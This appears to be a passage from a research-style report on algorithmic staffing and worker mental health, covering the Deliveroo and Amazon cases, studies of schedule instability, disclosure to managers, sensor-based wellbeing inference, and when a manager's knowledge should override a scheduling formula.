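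Deliveroo rejected the decision. Matteo Sarzana, its general manager in Italy, told the press that the trial had not produced a single case of "objective and real discrimination" and that the ruling was hypothetical. A spokesperson said that the booking model was optional and that Deliveroo no longer used it in any market, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

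Sarzana's point was reasonable, but it was not a legal defence. Italian law allows unions to bring a claim of collective discrimination without naming a victim, so the court did not need to find a rider who had lost work through illness. The ruling establishes that the rule would put such a rider at a disadvantage, but not how many riders this happened to or whether anyone's health suffered.

### Amazon's leave records

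Deliveroo did not ask riders why they were absent. Amazon asked its US employees and often approved their absences, but then sometimes dismissed them for those absences.

*Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem*, published by The New York Times in October 2021, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents. Amazon managed leave requests with programs from several suppliers, including Salesforce, Oracle and Kronos, that did not connect properly. Staff had to enter many approved leaves by hand, which took 67 full-time employees in the autumn of 2020. If an approval did not reach the attendance software, the software marked the employee as a no-show. The employee could then receive job abandonment notices and be dismissed. Current and former human resources staff told the newspaper that this had happened to workers across the country who were dealing with medical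 problems and other crises.

Dan Cavagnaro, who had worked with Castillo on Staten Island, took leave in 2020 and submitted a doctor's note with a June return date. He could not reach anyone at Amazon to discuss coming back. The attendance system recorded him as a no-show, he began to receive notices, and in July he lost his job. In his last email, which nobody answered, he wrote in capital letters that he wished to remain employed. Amazon offered him the job back after The New York Times asked about him, and a spokesperson said the company should have handled his case better.

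Most workers in his position do not have a reporter asking questions for them. In the interview *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs* (Brancaccio, Conlon and Garretson, 2021), the reporter Jodi Kantor said that human resources staff knew about the mistaken dismissals and tried to reinstate people who came back to them, but that very often the workers disappeared. A count of corrected dismissals will therefore be lower than the number of mistaken ones.

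Related errors in pay can go uncorrected for a long time. Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma who had just had a baby, noticed that her pay was $90 short out of $540. The error kept recurring after she reported it, so she emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. An investigation then found that Amazon had been underpaying people on leave for at least a year and a half, and that the fault might have affected as many as 179 other warehouses.

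Amazon accepted much of this. Bethany Reyes, whom the company had recently put in charge of fixing the leave system, called the mistaken dismissals "the most dire issue that you could have". Amazon said it was hiring hundreds of people and connecting its systems, with a permanent link between the programs due in March 2022. But in a statement to Brancaccio and colleagues, the company denied that the problems were widespread or ongoing and said that, with its new controls, less than 1% of people had an issue while on paid leave.

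That figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out people on unpaid leave, and an "issue" could mean anything from a short pay cheque to a dismissal. Amazon had earlier declined to say how many workers the mistaken firings and lost benefits had affected.

Later disputes show how hard it is for an outsider to tell a lost record from a real absence. In May 2022 Amazon dismissed a worker named Cusick for job abandonment, and he suggested that the automated personnel system might have done it arbitrarily. Amazon replied that his approved leave had ended in late April and that he had not returned even though the company had contacted him and extended the leave, Fortune (2022) reports. A disabled warehouse worker named Lyster sued Amazon, alleging that it had deducted time from her leave balance and threatened to fire her for missing work while she waited for work adjustments. Amazon denied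 breaking the law and said that a dedicated team reviewed each request individually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Attendance Policy Punishes Disability, Lawsuit Says*.

Better records would not have settled every case. Leslie Tullis, a corporate employee at Amazon in Seattle, had approved leave that allowed her to miss work at short notice because of domestic violence. In June 2019 she took two days off in an emergency, missed a deadline by two days and lost her job. Washington's attorney general accused Amazon of illegal retaliation. Amazon denied this and said her performance had faltered while she was not on leave. Her managers knew why she was away, and the dispute is about what they did with that knowledge.

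Amazon's measure of *time off task* tracked every moment a warehouse worker strayed from an assignment and, by default, counted the lost time against the worker. Managers were supposed to ask what had happened and enter any excuse they considered legitimate, such as a broken machine. One day in 2019, Dayana Santos lost her usual place in robotics because her bus was late. She then waited for a new assignment that never came through, found her station occupied and walked around the warehouse looking for another. Amazon fired her that afternoon. A judge later sided with her in her claim for unemployment benefits because she had never been warned and Amazon had not proved that she was off task.

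In June 2021, after repeated questions from The New York Times, Amazon stopped firing people for a single bad day and made those it had fired for that reason eligible for rehire. The company said it had been reconsidering the policy for months, and that slow work and time off task together accounted for less than 1% of dismissals in 2019.

### What the studies of schedules and health found

The two cases are about lost work and pay. The largest body of evidence on health is about unstable schedules. Schneider and Harknett (2016, later revised) surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large US retail and food service companies between June 2016 and October 2017. They recruited the workers through Facebook advertisements aimed at employees of those companies and offered a chance to win an iPad.

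The Shift Project's *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, the researchers' summary of the results, describes how unstable the schedules were. About two-thirds of the workers got their schedules less than two weeks ahead. Half had worked a "clopening", a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning, and 26% had been on call. In the previous month 14% had had a shift cancelled, and this group was clearly worse off:

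| Outcome | Shift cancelled in the past month | No shift cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 64% | Under 50% |
| Fair or poor sleep | 82% | 72% |
| "Not too happy" | 43% | 26% |

The comparison adjusts for age, wages, household income, weekly hours, family circumstances and several other differences between workers. Schedules were more strongly related to all three outcomes than hourly wages were, even though wages get much more attention.

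The survey's main weakness is that people chose whether to take part. Only 1.2% of the advertisement displays produced any survey data, and workers with a grievance about their hours may have been more likely to answer. Schneider and Harknett weighted the sample to match the demographics of similar workers. They also ran advertisements with opposing messages, such as too few hours and too much work, to test whether attracting different kinds of people changed the results. On one question they could compare with a national survey, 50% of their respondents had no control over their schedules, against 49% in the national survey.

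Weighting does not establish that unstable schedules cause distress. Each person reported their schedule and their mood in the same questionnaire, and a badly run store might both cancel shifts and make its staff miserable in other ways. The Shift Project assumes the association is causal when it estimates that ending on-call shifts would cut distress among affected workers by 15 percentage points. The same caution applies to *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020), which used newer data on more than 16,000 service workers and linked unstable schedules to difficulty falling asleep, waking during the night and waking up tired.

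In an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap, researchers randomly assigned some of 28 stores to steadier scheduling, which included more consistent shift times and an app for swapping shifts. Productivity rose by 5.1% in those stores, employees reported better sleep, and parents among them reported less stress. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the schedules caused these improvements, although the experiment covered only 28 stores of one retailer. The productivity result also suggests that steadier hours need not cost the employer money.

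Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon use a much larger data set of 280 million shifts at 20 chains. Shift records are better evidence of what people worked than questionnaires, which rely on memory. But clock-in records don't show how people slept, so answering this question also requires health data, even with a data set of that size.

Research on algorithmic management itself is newer and weaker. *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 peer-reviewed papers and six institutional reports from 2022 to 2024. Overall, it found that management by software tends to raise workload and time pressure while reducing workers' control and contact with colleagues. It linked this imbalance to stress, burnout, and health problems including anxiety and depression. Much of the research is about platform workers, such as delivery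 riders, who may have no human supervisor.

Bowdler and colleagues summarise the same review and highlight two large surveys. In a survey of 27,250 workers across the European Union, each one-unit increase in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks (features of work, such as overload, that can damage mental health) and a 16.5% rise in health issues. In a survey of 5,141 Nordic workers, stress was nearly twice as high where employers used algorithmic management intensively as where they did not use it. The European figures come from a report on the surveillance of remote workers, so they may reflect the effects of being watched more than those of being scheduled. Bowdler and colleagues call for studies that follow workers over time and note that the field lacks a generally accepted measure of exposure to algorithmic management. They also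 report that the harm seems smaller where workers understand how the software works and have a say in how employers use it.

### Did missing context cause the harm?

Most research on unstable schedules cannot show whether incomplete data about workers causes the harm. Schneider and Harknett compared workers whose employers had cancelled their shifts with workers whose employers had not. The comparison does not show whether a manager knew about a worker's depression, or would have kept the shift if they had known. A cancelled shift costs the worker money and disrupts the week even if the manager knows everything about them. Unstable hours were also common long before scheduling algorithms, so a harmful schedule alone is not evidence that the software is at fault.

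The Gap experiment comes a little closer because it included an app for swapping shifts. An employee can use such an app to avoid a bad night without telling anyone why, so the schedule reflects a private fact that neither the software nor the manager has. But Gap introduced the app together with the other changes, so the overall result does not show how much of the benefit came from swapping.

The direct evidence comes from individual cases. Amazon's mistaken dismissals are the most convincing because the causal chain is short. The leave was approved, the approval did not reach the attendance software, and the employee lost the job. Amazon accepted that this had happened. The Deliveroo case is good evidence about its ranking rule, and one rider testified about the effects of a lower score. The lawsuits and disputed dismissals add allegations that the company denies. In all these cases, the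 documented loss is work or income, and nobody measured the workers' health before and after.

The missing information in these cases was also fairly easy to supply. Cavagnaro wanted Amazon to know about his leave, and a sick Deliveroo rider would presumably have been glad to send a doctor's note. Ana, by contrast, told one person about her depression in confidence and may not want it on file. Neither the cases here nor the reported complaints about Amazon's 2026 staffing pilot document harm from a staffing recommendation that lacked a fact only the supervisor knew. It is reasonable to infer from research on sleep and workload that such harm occurs, but its frequency is unknown.

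In a fairly simple trial, an employer could let supervisors in randomly chosen teams block a shift for a named person without giving a reason, then compare sleep, sickness absence and resignations over six months with those in unchanged teams. The trial would need to measure everyone in each team, because when one person comes off a night shift, another has to work it.

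## Who knows about an employee's mental health, and how reliably

Ana's manager can correct the software's recommendations about her night shifts only because Ana told the manager about her depression. Many employees in her position tell nobody at work. Their managers have to rely on what they can see, and an employer might try to infer the rest from phones, wearable devices or cameras. Each of these sources is often wrong, and the errors usually hurt the worker.

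### What workers tell their managers

Survey estimates of how many workers tell a manager about a mental health problem vary widely. *Workers' Decisions to Disclose a Mental Health Issue to Managers* (Dewa, van Weeghel and colleagues, 2021) used a 2018 Dutch survey. *Nearly half of workers with disabilities hide impact of health condition* (Institute for Work & Health, 2026) covers Canadians whose physical or mental condition limited their work. *Mental health diagnoses widespread* (Canadian HR Reporter) describes a June 2025 national survey of 5,008 employed Canadians. Ipsos (2026) polled full-time US employees at companies with at least 100 staff.

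| Source | Who answered | Share who told |
|---|---|---|
| Dewa and colleagues | 332 Dutch workers who had ever had a mental health issue | 73% told their manager |
| Institute for Work & Health | 695 Canadian workers with a limiting condition | 58% told their supervisor |
| Canadian HR Reporter | Canadian workers ever diagnosed with a mental illness or neurodevelopmental condition | 42% told someone at work |
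| Ipsos | 2,153 US employees, well or unwell | 15% told their manager in the past year that work was harming their mental health |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The US figure looks very small because it includes people with nothing to report. In the same poll, 38% said their mental health had suffered in the past year because of demands at work. If everyone who told their manager was among that 38%, about two in five of the people affected did so.

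The Canadian figure of 42% counts people who told anyone at work about their diagnosis. Only 54% of them told a supervisor, which is about 23% of everyone with a diagnosis. They told co-workers more often than supervisors, and human resources departments much less often. However, the diagnosis could date from any point in a person's life, so some workers with a diagnosis may have had no current condition to disclose.

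The Dutch figure is high partly because many workers felt they had to tell their manager. Of those who did, 40% said they had no choice once they had reported sick. Dutch employers must also pay sick workers for two years whatever the cause, and Dewa and colleagues suggest this makes employers keener to prevent long absences. But a manager who learns of a problem only when the worker reports sick has learned too late to adjust the shifts before the absence. A British worker interviewed for *Mental health first aid in the workplace* described holding back "until it reached a point where I had to say something".

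A manager who knows about an employee's condition may still not know how severe it is. In the survey by the Institute for Work & Health, 21% of the workers had told their supervisor about their limitations but were also hiding difficulties from people at work. They made up more than a third of the workers who had told their supervisor. Hiding difficulties was more common among workers with mental or cognitive conditions and those with unpredictable symptoms. Ana's manager could know about her depression and still wrongly believe that she was sleeping better.

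Other workers give a different explanation for their difficulties. *Anticipated and experienced stigma and discrimination in the workplace* covers people with major depression in 35 countries, about 40% of whom reported hiding it at work. Some preferred to say they were tired or had a physical problem. "I'm exhausted, can I come off nights?" may tell a manager enough to make a staffing decision. An invented back injury is less useful, because the manager may assign lighter lifting but keep the worker on nights.

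### Why others say nothing

Fear is one reason employees don't talk about their mental health at work, though surveys differ on how important it is. Ipsos found that, of the 829 US employees who were uncomfortable sharing about their mental health at work, 41% cited stigma or judgment, 33% did not want to seem weak and 23% feared retaliation or lost opportunities. In the same group, 39% gave as a reason that nobody else at work talked about it.

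The Dutch workers who had actually kept quiet gave milder reasons. Of these 89 people, 45% preferred to deal with the problem alone, 27% thought it would not affect their work and only 17% feared for their careers. Ipsos asked only people who had already said they were uncomfortable, so they were bound to mention fear more often.

*OSH Pulse 2025* (2025), an interview survey of more than 28,000 workers across Europe by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, found that 48% thought disclosing a mental health condition could harm their career. In the country breakdown on OSHwiki, the agency's online encyclopaedia, about 71% of Hungarian workers disagreed that disclosure would hurt their career, yet only 32% felt comfortable talking to their manager about mental health, the lowest share it reports. In Sweden, where a similar 70% disagreed, about 80% felt comfortable. An employer that removed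 every career risk might still not hear from people who find the conversation itself uncomfortable.

HRD's *Mental health stigma still blocking disclosure at work* (2026) reports that 49% of workers in Canada would feel comfortable telling their manager about a mental health issue. Mental Health UK's *Burnout Report 2026* (2026) found that 35% of workers in Britain would not feel comfortable discussing high stress with a manager, and 39% of those aged 18 to 24. Stated willingness is a poor guide to how many workers tell a manager. In the US poll, 51% were comfortable with the idea of telling a manager that work was harming their mental health, more than three times the share who had done it that year.

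In the US, 57% of workers would be comfortable discussing mental health with their manager, but only 39% with human resources. Staffing software usually draws on the kind of records human resources keeps, so what workers are willing to share is more likely to reach their manager than the software.

### What telling costs

Of 243 Dutch workers who told their manager about their mental health, about 88% called the experience positive, usually because the manager supported them. The other 30 had a bad experience, and 14 of them, about 6% of everyone who told, said they lost their job as a result. That is a serious risk for someone deciding whether to mention a bad month.

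These results provide little evidence about what would happen if the workers who kept quiet spoke up too, because people choose whom to tell. Of those who told, 44% cited a good relationship with their manager. Among those who kept quiet, 84% were also satisfied with their decision. Workers seem to judge their own managers fairly well, so a campaign urging everyone to be open could push some of them into a conversation they had good reason to avoid.

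An experiment gives better evidence of how managers use the information. Researchers at Ghent University asked 405 British and American managers to rate 1,620 fictitious candidates for promotion, some of whom had a gap in their work record attributed to burnout, parental leave or an accident. Candidates with a past burnout scored 34 percentage points lower than candidates with no gap, according to the university's account, *Employees with a history of burnout have lowest chances of selection* (2023). Managers gave the burnout more weight than the candidates' performance records.

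Sterkens, Baert and colleagues (2021), in *Why Making Promotion after a Burnout Is like Boiling the Ocean*, traced almost half of the promotion penalty for candidates with a past burnout to four beliefs about them. Managers thought they would be worse leaders, cope less well with stress, set a poorer example and have fewer chances of finding another job. The penalty may be smaller in practice, because these managers judged written profiles, and a manager who has worked with an employee for five years knows far more about her. But the manager who takes her off night shifts out of kindness may also decide next year whether she can run a team.

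Survey figures on discrimination are harder to use. Ipsos found that 9% of US employees had felt discriminated against or looked down on at work because of their mental health. That percentage is based on all employees, including those who had nothing to disclose, so the rate among those who told someone could be much higher.

Not disclosing a health problem can also harm an employee. Staff at a Dutch university interviewed for *Opening up?* said that colleagues who don't know about the problem may conclude that the person can't do the job, and that anyone who has said nothing is unlikely to have their work adjusted. Even among the Canadians who had told their supervisor, only about a quarter received support for their condition, compared with under 10% of those who had not.

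### What managers notice

Some managers notice signs of depression or anxiety in an employee without being told. Bertilsson, Klinkhammer and colleagues (2021), in *How Managers Find Out About Common Mental Disorders Among Their Employees*, surveyed 1,810 Swedish managers who had recently had an employee with one of these conditions, and asked how they had learned about the latest case. Of these managers, 23% learned only by noticing changes in the person's behaviour or work, and 31% only because the employee told them. Another 29% noticed something and also found out in another way, usually with the employee's help.

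About half of these managers had seen some sign, but the survey included only managers who knew of at least one case. A manager whose depressed employees all hid it would report no cases and be excluded from the sample, so the survey cannot show how many cases managers miss.

Measuring what managers miss requires asking employees separately. Maslić Seršić and Režić (2024), in *Do immediate supervisors underestimate burnout in subordinates?*, studied 48 pairs of nurses at a hospital in Zagreb. In each pair, one nurse answered 23 questions about their own burnout, and the head nurse of the ward answered the same questions about that nurse. A correlation of 1 in the last column would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

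| Part of burnout | Rated high by the nurse | Rated high by the head nurse | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | 30 of 48 | 15 of 48 | 0.49 |
| Trouble controlling emotions | 24 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 0.45 |
| Trouble concentrating | 9 of 48 | 8 of 48 | −0.16 |
| Mental distance from the job | 10 of 48 | 10 of 48 | 0.14 |

The head nurses rated half as many people highly exhausted as the nurses themselves did, and exhaustion matters most in deciding who should work tonight. In the last row, head nurses and nurses each counted ten people as highly distant from the job, but the correlation is so low that they were probably counting mostly different people.

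These pairs had worked together for at least two years, and for seven on average, so unfamiliarity does not explain the gap. The study is small and comes from one hospital, and a nurse's own rating is not a diagnosis. Its overall agreement score (a kappa of 0.059, where 0 means no better than chance) is also hard to reconcile with the 62.5% agreement printed beside it, which makes the counts easier to trust than the score.

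Interviews suggest why managers fail to notice that an employee is struggling. de Rijk, Claeys and colleagues (2024) spoke to 17 managers in Belgian schools and health care who had each had an employee go on leave with burnout. Most remembered signs, such as tears in meetings, lost concentration, more frequent absences or unusually gruff emails. Those who had seen nothing often described the employee as an enthusiastic perfectionist, the last person they expected to burn out. One manager had been friends with the employee outside work and thought the friendship had masked the problem.

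Staffing software and a manager who judges people mainly by their results would both rate a hard-working perfectionist as dependable, so the manager adds little to the record the software already has.

The interviews have two weaknesses. People remember warning signs more easily once they know the outcome. The researchers also selected only cases in which the employee had gone on sick leave, so any manager who noticed early and prevented a burnout was left out.

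#### Large teams and remote work

Managers see less of each person in a large team. In the Swedish survey, the odds of having found out about an employee's mental health by noticing alone were about twice as high for managers with ten or fewer direct subordinates as for those with more than 30. For teams of 11 to 30, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The result covers only cases that managers discovered, and it would be stronger evidence if it also included those they missed.

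In the same survey, managers with a clearly negative attitude to depression had about 1.6 times the odds of having learned of an employee's mental health problem only by noticing it themselves. Bertilsson and colleagues suggest that employees are more willing to confide in managers with a positive attitude. If a manager always has to spot problems unaided, employees may be unwilling to tell them.

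There is less evidence on remote work. De Rijk and colleagues excluded cases from the pandemic because working from home might have hidden the early symptoms. That assumption is sensible, but they did not test it. A remote manager can't see that an employee looks worn out, but can still notice a change in how the employee writes. Shift work creates a similar problem when the manager works days and the employee works nights, even in the same building.

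### Does training help managers?

*Preliminary Analyses Showed Short-Term Mental Health Improvements after a Single-Day Manager Training*, a German study, assumes that early symptoms should be "easily detected by colleagues or supervisors". The Zagreb results suggest this is optimistic, but perhaps managers could learn to detect them.

The best-known test is a randomised trial that Milligan-Saville and colleagues published in 2017. An Australian fire service gave some of its managers mental health training, and work-related sick leave fell among their firefighters relative to those whose managers were not trained. The result is valuable because sick leave comes from records rather than managers' opinions of themselves. However, it does not show that the managers became better at noticing distress. They may have handled the cases they already knew about better, for instance by staying in touch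 with people who were off sick.

Studies of an online course called HeadCoach focused more on managers' confidence. *A New Online Mental Health Training Program for Workplace Managers* reports a pilot in which 39 of the 66 invited managers took part and 22 provided complete data. It found that managers' knowledge of their role and their confidence in talking to employees about mental illness rose, but there was no comparison group. *A protocol for the HeadCoach trial* describes a plan for a larger randomised trial, with a target of 168 managers and self-reported confidence as its main outcome.

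Managers' confidence is a weak measure of how accurately they judge employees' mental health. In the US poll, 81% of managers already felt prepared to support the mental health of their direct reports, and the head nurses in Zagreb might well have said the same. A better test would compare managers' ratings with employees' own ratings before and after the course.

Observational evidence suggests that training makes people more willing to talk. In the Swedish survey, managers trained on depression and anxiety were no more likely than others to have found out about an employee's mental health problems by noticing alone. In the US, 43% of employees at companies that offer mental health training worried about being judged for sharing their struggles, compared with 52% at companies that don't, according to Ipsos' *Most Employees Say Mental Health Talk is Work-Appropriate; Stigma Persists* (2026).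 Considerate employers may be more likely to offer training, so the training itself may not explain the difference.

*Prevention of sick leave at the workplace*, the protocol for a Swedish trial, describes a programme that trains managers to help employees work through their problems. A questionnaire identifies the employees, so managers do not have to guess who is struggling. Employees qualify if they score three or more on a standard 12-question test of psychological health, or if they say they are at risk of sick leave. The method depends on employees answering honestly and accepting that their manager will learn the result.

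### Inferring wellbeing from sensors

Sensors appeal to employers because they need neither a confession nor an observant manager. The method usually has four steps:

1. A phone, wristband, computer or camera records raw signals, such as location or movement.
2. Software condenses these into daily measures, such as how many places somebody visited.
3. A group of volunteers answers questions about their mood or symptoms over the same period, and a program learns which measures go with which answers.
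4. The program then estimates the answers of people who have not been asked.

The program learns to predict answers to a questionnaire, so everything depends on what the questionnaire asks and how the researchers combine the answers. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a system for sensing wellbeing at work, shows this unusually clearly. Participants rate nine things, including mood from −3 to +3, and tiredness, enthusiasm, immersion in work and stress from 0 to 6. The system is trained to estimate six separate states and this overall score:

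$$W=\frac{V+E+S}{3}$$

*V* is mood plus 3, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 6. *E*, for engagement, is the average of enthusiasm and immersion. *S* is 6 minus stress, so that a higher number is always better.

The formula for overall wellbeing leaves out tiredness. Suppose that Ana is in a good mood (+2), absorbed in her work (5 for both enthusiasm and immersion) and hardly stressed (1), but as tired as the scale allows. Then *V*, *E* and *S* are all 5, and her overall wellbeing is 5 out of 6. The system estimates tiredness separately, but a scheduler that received only the overall score would rate her an excellent choice for the night shift, even if the sensors had worked perfectly.

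#### How accurate the estimates are

Sensors can detect some signs of poor mental health, but models that use the data are less reliable for people they weren't trained on. Early research on college students found links between phone data and depression or stress, and later studies linked movement patterns to the severity of depressive symptoms. The GLOBEM benchmark tested 18 algorithms on four datasets collected over time. *PULSE* (2026) notes that when researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, many of the results for detecting depression were near chance.

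An employer that buys such a product has the same problem, since the vendor will have trained it on other people. High accuracy on the vendor's own volunteers would therefore be weak evidence of how well it performs in a warehouse in Ohio. *OAK-Mind* (November 2026) still described transfer to new settings as a challenge for the field. It proposes having several language models interpret the sensor data using existing knowledge, without first training on that data. This might reduce the dependence on one group's habits, but the models still have to infer what a pattern means for a particular person.

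Inferring mental health from behaviour is difficult because the same behaviour can have different causes. Someone who stays indoors all Saturday might be depressed, or might be recovering from five night shifts in a row. Some researchers have responded by grouping people whose movements relate to their symptoms in similar ways. Work schedules add to the difficulty because they change when people sleep and move. A model trained on people who work days could easily misclassify a new night worker as ill.

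Even a much better model would raise many false alarms. Dewa and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of workers have a mental disorder in any 30-day period. If a tool correctly flagged 80% of them and correctly cleared 80% of everyone else, then among 1,000 workers it would flag 88 of the 110 with a disorder and miss 22. It would also flag 178 of the 890 without one, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. A pattern in their phone data could therefore lead a healthy employee to lose night pay or acquire the reputation that kept the Ghent candidates from being promoted.

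#### Faces, cameras and consent

Facial expressions are even less direct evidence of what a scheduler needs to know. *WELD* (2025) presents several years of expression data from a small team at one organisation, collected with existing security equipment. A camera can record that a shop assistant smiled all afternoon, but smiling may be part of the job. Collecting more expression data does not remove this gap between sensed behaviour and felt wellbeing, which Das Swain and colleagues examined in 2022.

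*WELD* counts it as a limitation of wearable devices that people have to charge them, wear them and calibrate them. A worker might see this as an advantage, because taking off a wristband is a way of refusing. Nobody can take off a security camera. Workers who object to such systems have a stronger case than general discomfort with technology. Ana chose whom to tell, when to tell them and how much to say. A sensor takes those choices away, and could raise a suspicion about her before she has decided whether to see a doctor. (The law in some places bans or limits this kind of monitoring.)

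The case for sensing is much better when only the worker sees the results. If Ana reads in a private message that she has slept badly for ten nights, she might ask for a change of shift. If the estimate is wrong, she can ignore it, and her employer never sees it.

### Which source suits which fact

The worker is the best source on what limits to their hours or duties they need. Only they know how they sleep after a night shift, for example, and they can ask to come off nights without naming their condition. Some countries already separate the limit from the diagnosis. Swedish medical certificates show the employer how an illness affects someone's capacity to work, but not what the illness is. In Canada, according to Opening Minds, employers are generally entitled to information about restrictions but not to a diagnosis. Colleagues may still guess at the reason for a limit, but it reveals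 less than a diagnosis.

Managers are better placed to notice a sudden change that the worker hasn't mentioned, such as tears in a meeting or a run of uncharacteristic mistakes. But they often misjudge the cause, so it is better to ask the employee a question than to reassign them based on the change alone. Some of the Belgian managers took tasks away from employees without discussing it with them. Ana might welcome that, or she might have been relying on the work to keep her going. Asking "would you rather swap tonight?" lets her decide without having to explain.

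Sensor estimates are too unreliable to use in deciding any individual's shifts. An employer that wants to know whether a whole department is exhausted could find out more cheaply with an anonymous questionnaire. Researchers already use questionnaires to train the models that produce the sensor estimates.

None of these sources will identify an employee who hides a mental health problem well and tells nobody. The only protection for that person is a schedule everyone can tolerate, with enough rest between shifts and a way to swap shifts without giving a reason.

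## When outside information should change a recommendation

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl described a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on past Fridays would put the chance of a visit this week at 90%, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken a leg would put it near zero. Recht (2025) retells the case in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The formula makes no mistake, but it lacks one decisive fact. Ana's manager, like the observer, knows such a fact when the software recommends Ana for the night shift.

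Meehl accepted that people can spot exceptions a formula misses, such as a broken leg that will keep a professor from his usual trip to the movies, but he warned that they find such exceptions too often. The same observer might also overrule the formula because the professor looked tired, and the harm from needless corrections can outweigh the gain from sound ones. Meehl proposed checking how often each kind of guess comes true, however the observer arrived at it.

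### Formulas compared with experts

The evidence for Meehl's warning predates his book. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners seeking parole on 21 factors, such as previous jobs and type of offence, giving each factor a 0 or a 1 and adding them up. His forecasts of who would keep to their parole were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. His forecasts of who would violate it were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula had to classify everyone.

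Recht summarises two later reviews. In one, formulas were clearly better on 46% of 136 predictions, experts were clearly better on under 6%, and the rest were close. In the other, formulas did better on 52% of 48 predictions and experts on 10%. So formulas often do no better than experts, but they seldom do worse.

For decisions about staff, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study compared a formula with experts who judged the same candidates. The figures are correlations between the prediction and the later result:

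| Result predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The strictest correction for formulas that fit their original sample too closely eliminated the advantage in two of the five results but did not reverse it in any.

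The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the candidates than the formula used, but the extra information alone was not enough to make their predictions more accurate than the formula's. Kuncel and colleagues attribute the experts' lower accuracy to how people combine facts. People give too much weight to whatever stands out, and they weigh the same fact differently from one candidate to the next. A formula that copies an expert's own average weights usually predicts better than the expert. Yet few practitioners combine information by rule, according to Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020).

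People are better at collecting information than at combining it, which is another reason for Ana's manager to enter a ban on night shifts and let the software rebuild the roster.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies managers who could overrule software. Fifteen firms introduced a test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst) for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

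Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better people. Length of stay mattered to the firms because half of all new workers left within about three months. Within the same pool of applicants, green and yellow applicants whom managers first passed over and hired later stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Where the firms recorded output per hour, workers hired as exceptions were no more productive.

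The firms did not assign discretion at random. The data also did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined would look like one who had ignored the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where it is less likely that all of them declined.

Hiring also differs from staffing in what the decision-maker knows about the worker. The recruiters relied on interviews and CVs and probably did not manage the workers day to day, whereas Ana's manager heard about her depression from Ana herself. The study is good evidence against trusting a manager's impression of a stranger, but it is weaker evidence against trusting what an employee has told the manager.

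### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that formulas outperform experts almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. Suppose 100 workers have identical records and 97 of them would cope with an extra shift. The best prediction from the records alone is that all 100 will cope, which is right 97 times. An expert who uses intuition to pick out three who will not cope will most likely pick three who would have, miss the three who would not, and be right only 94 times.

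The argument requires the manager and the software to have the same data. It therefore applies to a manager who has a bad feeling about the same attendance record the software uses, but not to one who knows about a real broken leg. To improve on the formula, the manager needs a fact that distinguishes one worker from the others with the same record.

The most accurate prediction in this example is that no worker will come to harm, which is wrong only for the three who do. Relying on it would protect nobody. Accuracy counts a needless precaution and a missed breakdown as one mistake each, but a staffing decision should weigh each mistake by how serious its consequences are.

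### The threshold

Let *B* be the benefit of assigning a shift, *L* the cost of the harm if it happens, and *p* the probability of harm. Assigning the shift is worth *B* − *pL* on average, and withholding it is worth nothing. The manager should therefore withhold it when

$$p>\frac{B}{L}$$

Physicians have used a similar rule to decide when to treat a patient since at least 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer published one.

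In an invented example, an extra shift is worth 200 and harm to the worker counts as a loss of 4,000, so the shift is worth assigning only if the chance of harm is below 200/4,000, or 5%. The shift would harm only vulnerable workers, who make up 3% of those with a given record. For workers with that record, the shift is worth an average of 200 − (3% × 4,000) = 80, so the software assigns it.

A manager called Dina voices concern about 60% of vulnerable workers and 8% of the others. The probability that a worker she is concerned about is vulnerable comes from Bayes' rule:

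$$\frac{0.03\times0.60}{0.03\times0.60+0.97\times0.08}\approx 0.19$$

This is well above 5%, so the company should withhold the shift. Another manager, Ed, also voices concern about 60% of vulnerable workers, but about 40% of the others too. For 1,000 workers, the two compare as follows:

| | Dina | Ed |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about vulnerable workers | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Concern about other workers | 78 of 970 | 388 of 970 |
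| Probability of harm, given concern | About 19% | About 4.4% |
| Average value of the shift, given concern | −553 | +23 |

Ed identifies as many vulnerable workers as Dina, but he worries about so many people that the risk for a worker he is concerned about is still below 5%, and the recommendation stands. (If harm also wiped out the benefit of the shift, the threshold would be 200/4,200, or 4.8%, and neither decision would change.) With these figures, a manager's concern should change the decision only if the manager voices it at least 1.7 times as often about vulnerable workers as about the others. The ratio is 7.5 for Dina and 1.5 for Ed.

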